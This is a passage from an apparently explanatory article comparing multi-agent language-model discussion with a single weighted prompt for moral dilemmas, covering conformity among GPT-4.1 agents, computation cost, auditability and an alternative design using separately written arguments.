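| One agent writes six contributions alone | Shift disappears | Shift disappears | Shift remains |

Most arguments reveal which side they support, so the tester should also remove the arguments' conclusions in the first condition. On current evidence, conformity is a good explanation for GPT-4.1's behaviour when models take turns, and rethinking is a plausible explanation for the shift among identical agents. Learning from reasons has the weakest support, which comes mainly from a panel that met once, where the consequentialist made a new calculation.

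### When one weighted prompt is enough

Discussion also takes more computation. Three agents with six rounds of discussion and one private reflection each need 21 model calls, compared with one for a weighted prompt. Each agent also rereads the discussion before every turn. If each contribution is 400 words, the agents read about 83,000 words of transcript in total to decide one dilemma.

A single prompt is also easier to predict and audit. A tester can change one weight, repeat the question and compare the answers. In a discussion, the result may also depend on who speaks first, how many rounds there are and whether the instructions mention consensus, and each of these needs its own test. A transcript gives an auditor more to read, but it can be misleading. Flechtner's groups scored 2.94 out of 4 for discussion quality, almost the same as a human group's 2.98, even though their reasoning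 improved much less.

With a single prompt, one model has to generate every view's objections itself, and the earlier tests showed that it may just follow the largest weight. An alternative is to have a separate agent write the case for each view without seeing the others, then put all the arguments into one prompt. The model scores every option for every view, and a program applies the weights and the voting rule. The agents can't conform to one another, and the tester can shuffle the arguments or delete them one at a time. If deleting an argument never changes another view's scores, the separate agents add computation without producing deliberation, and a single model can do the scoring without them.
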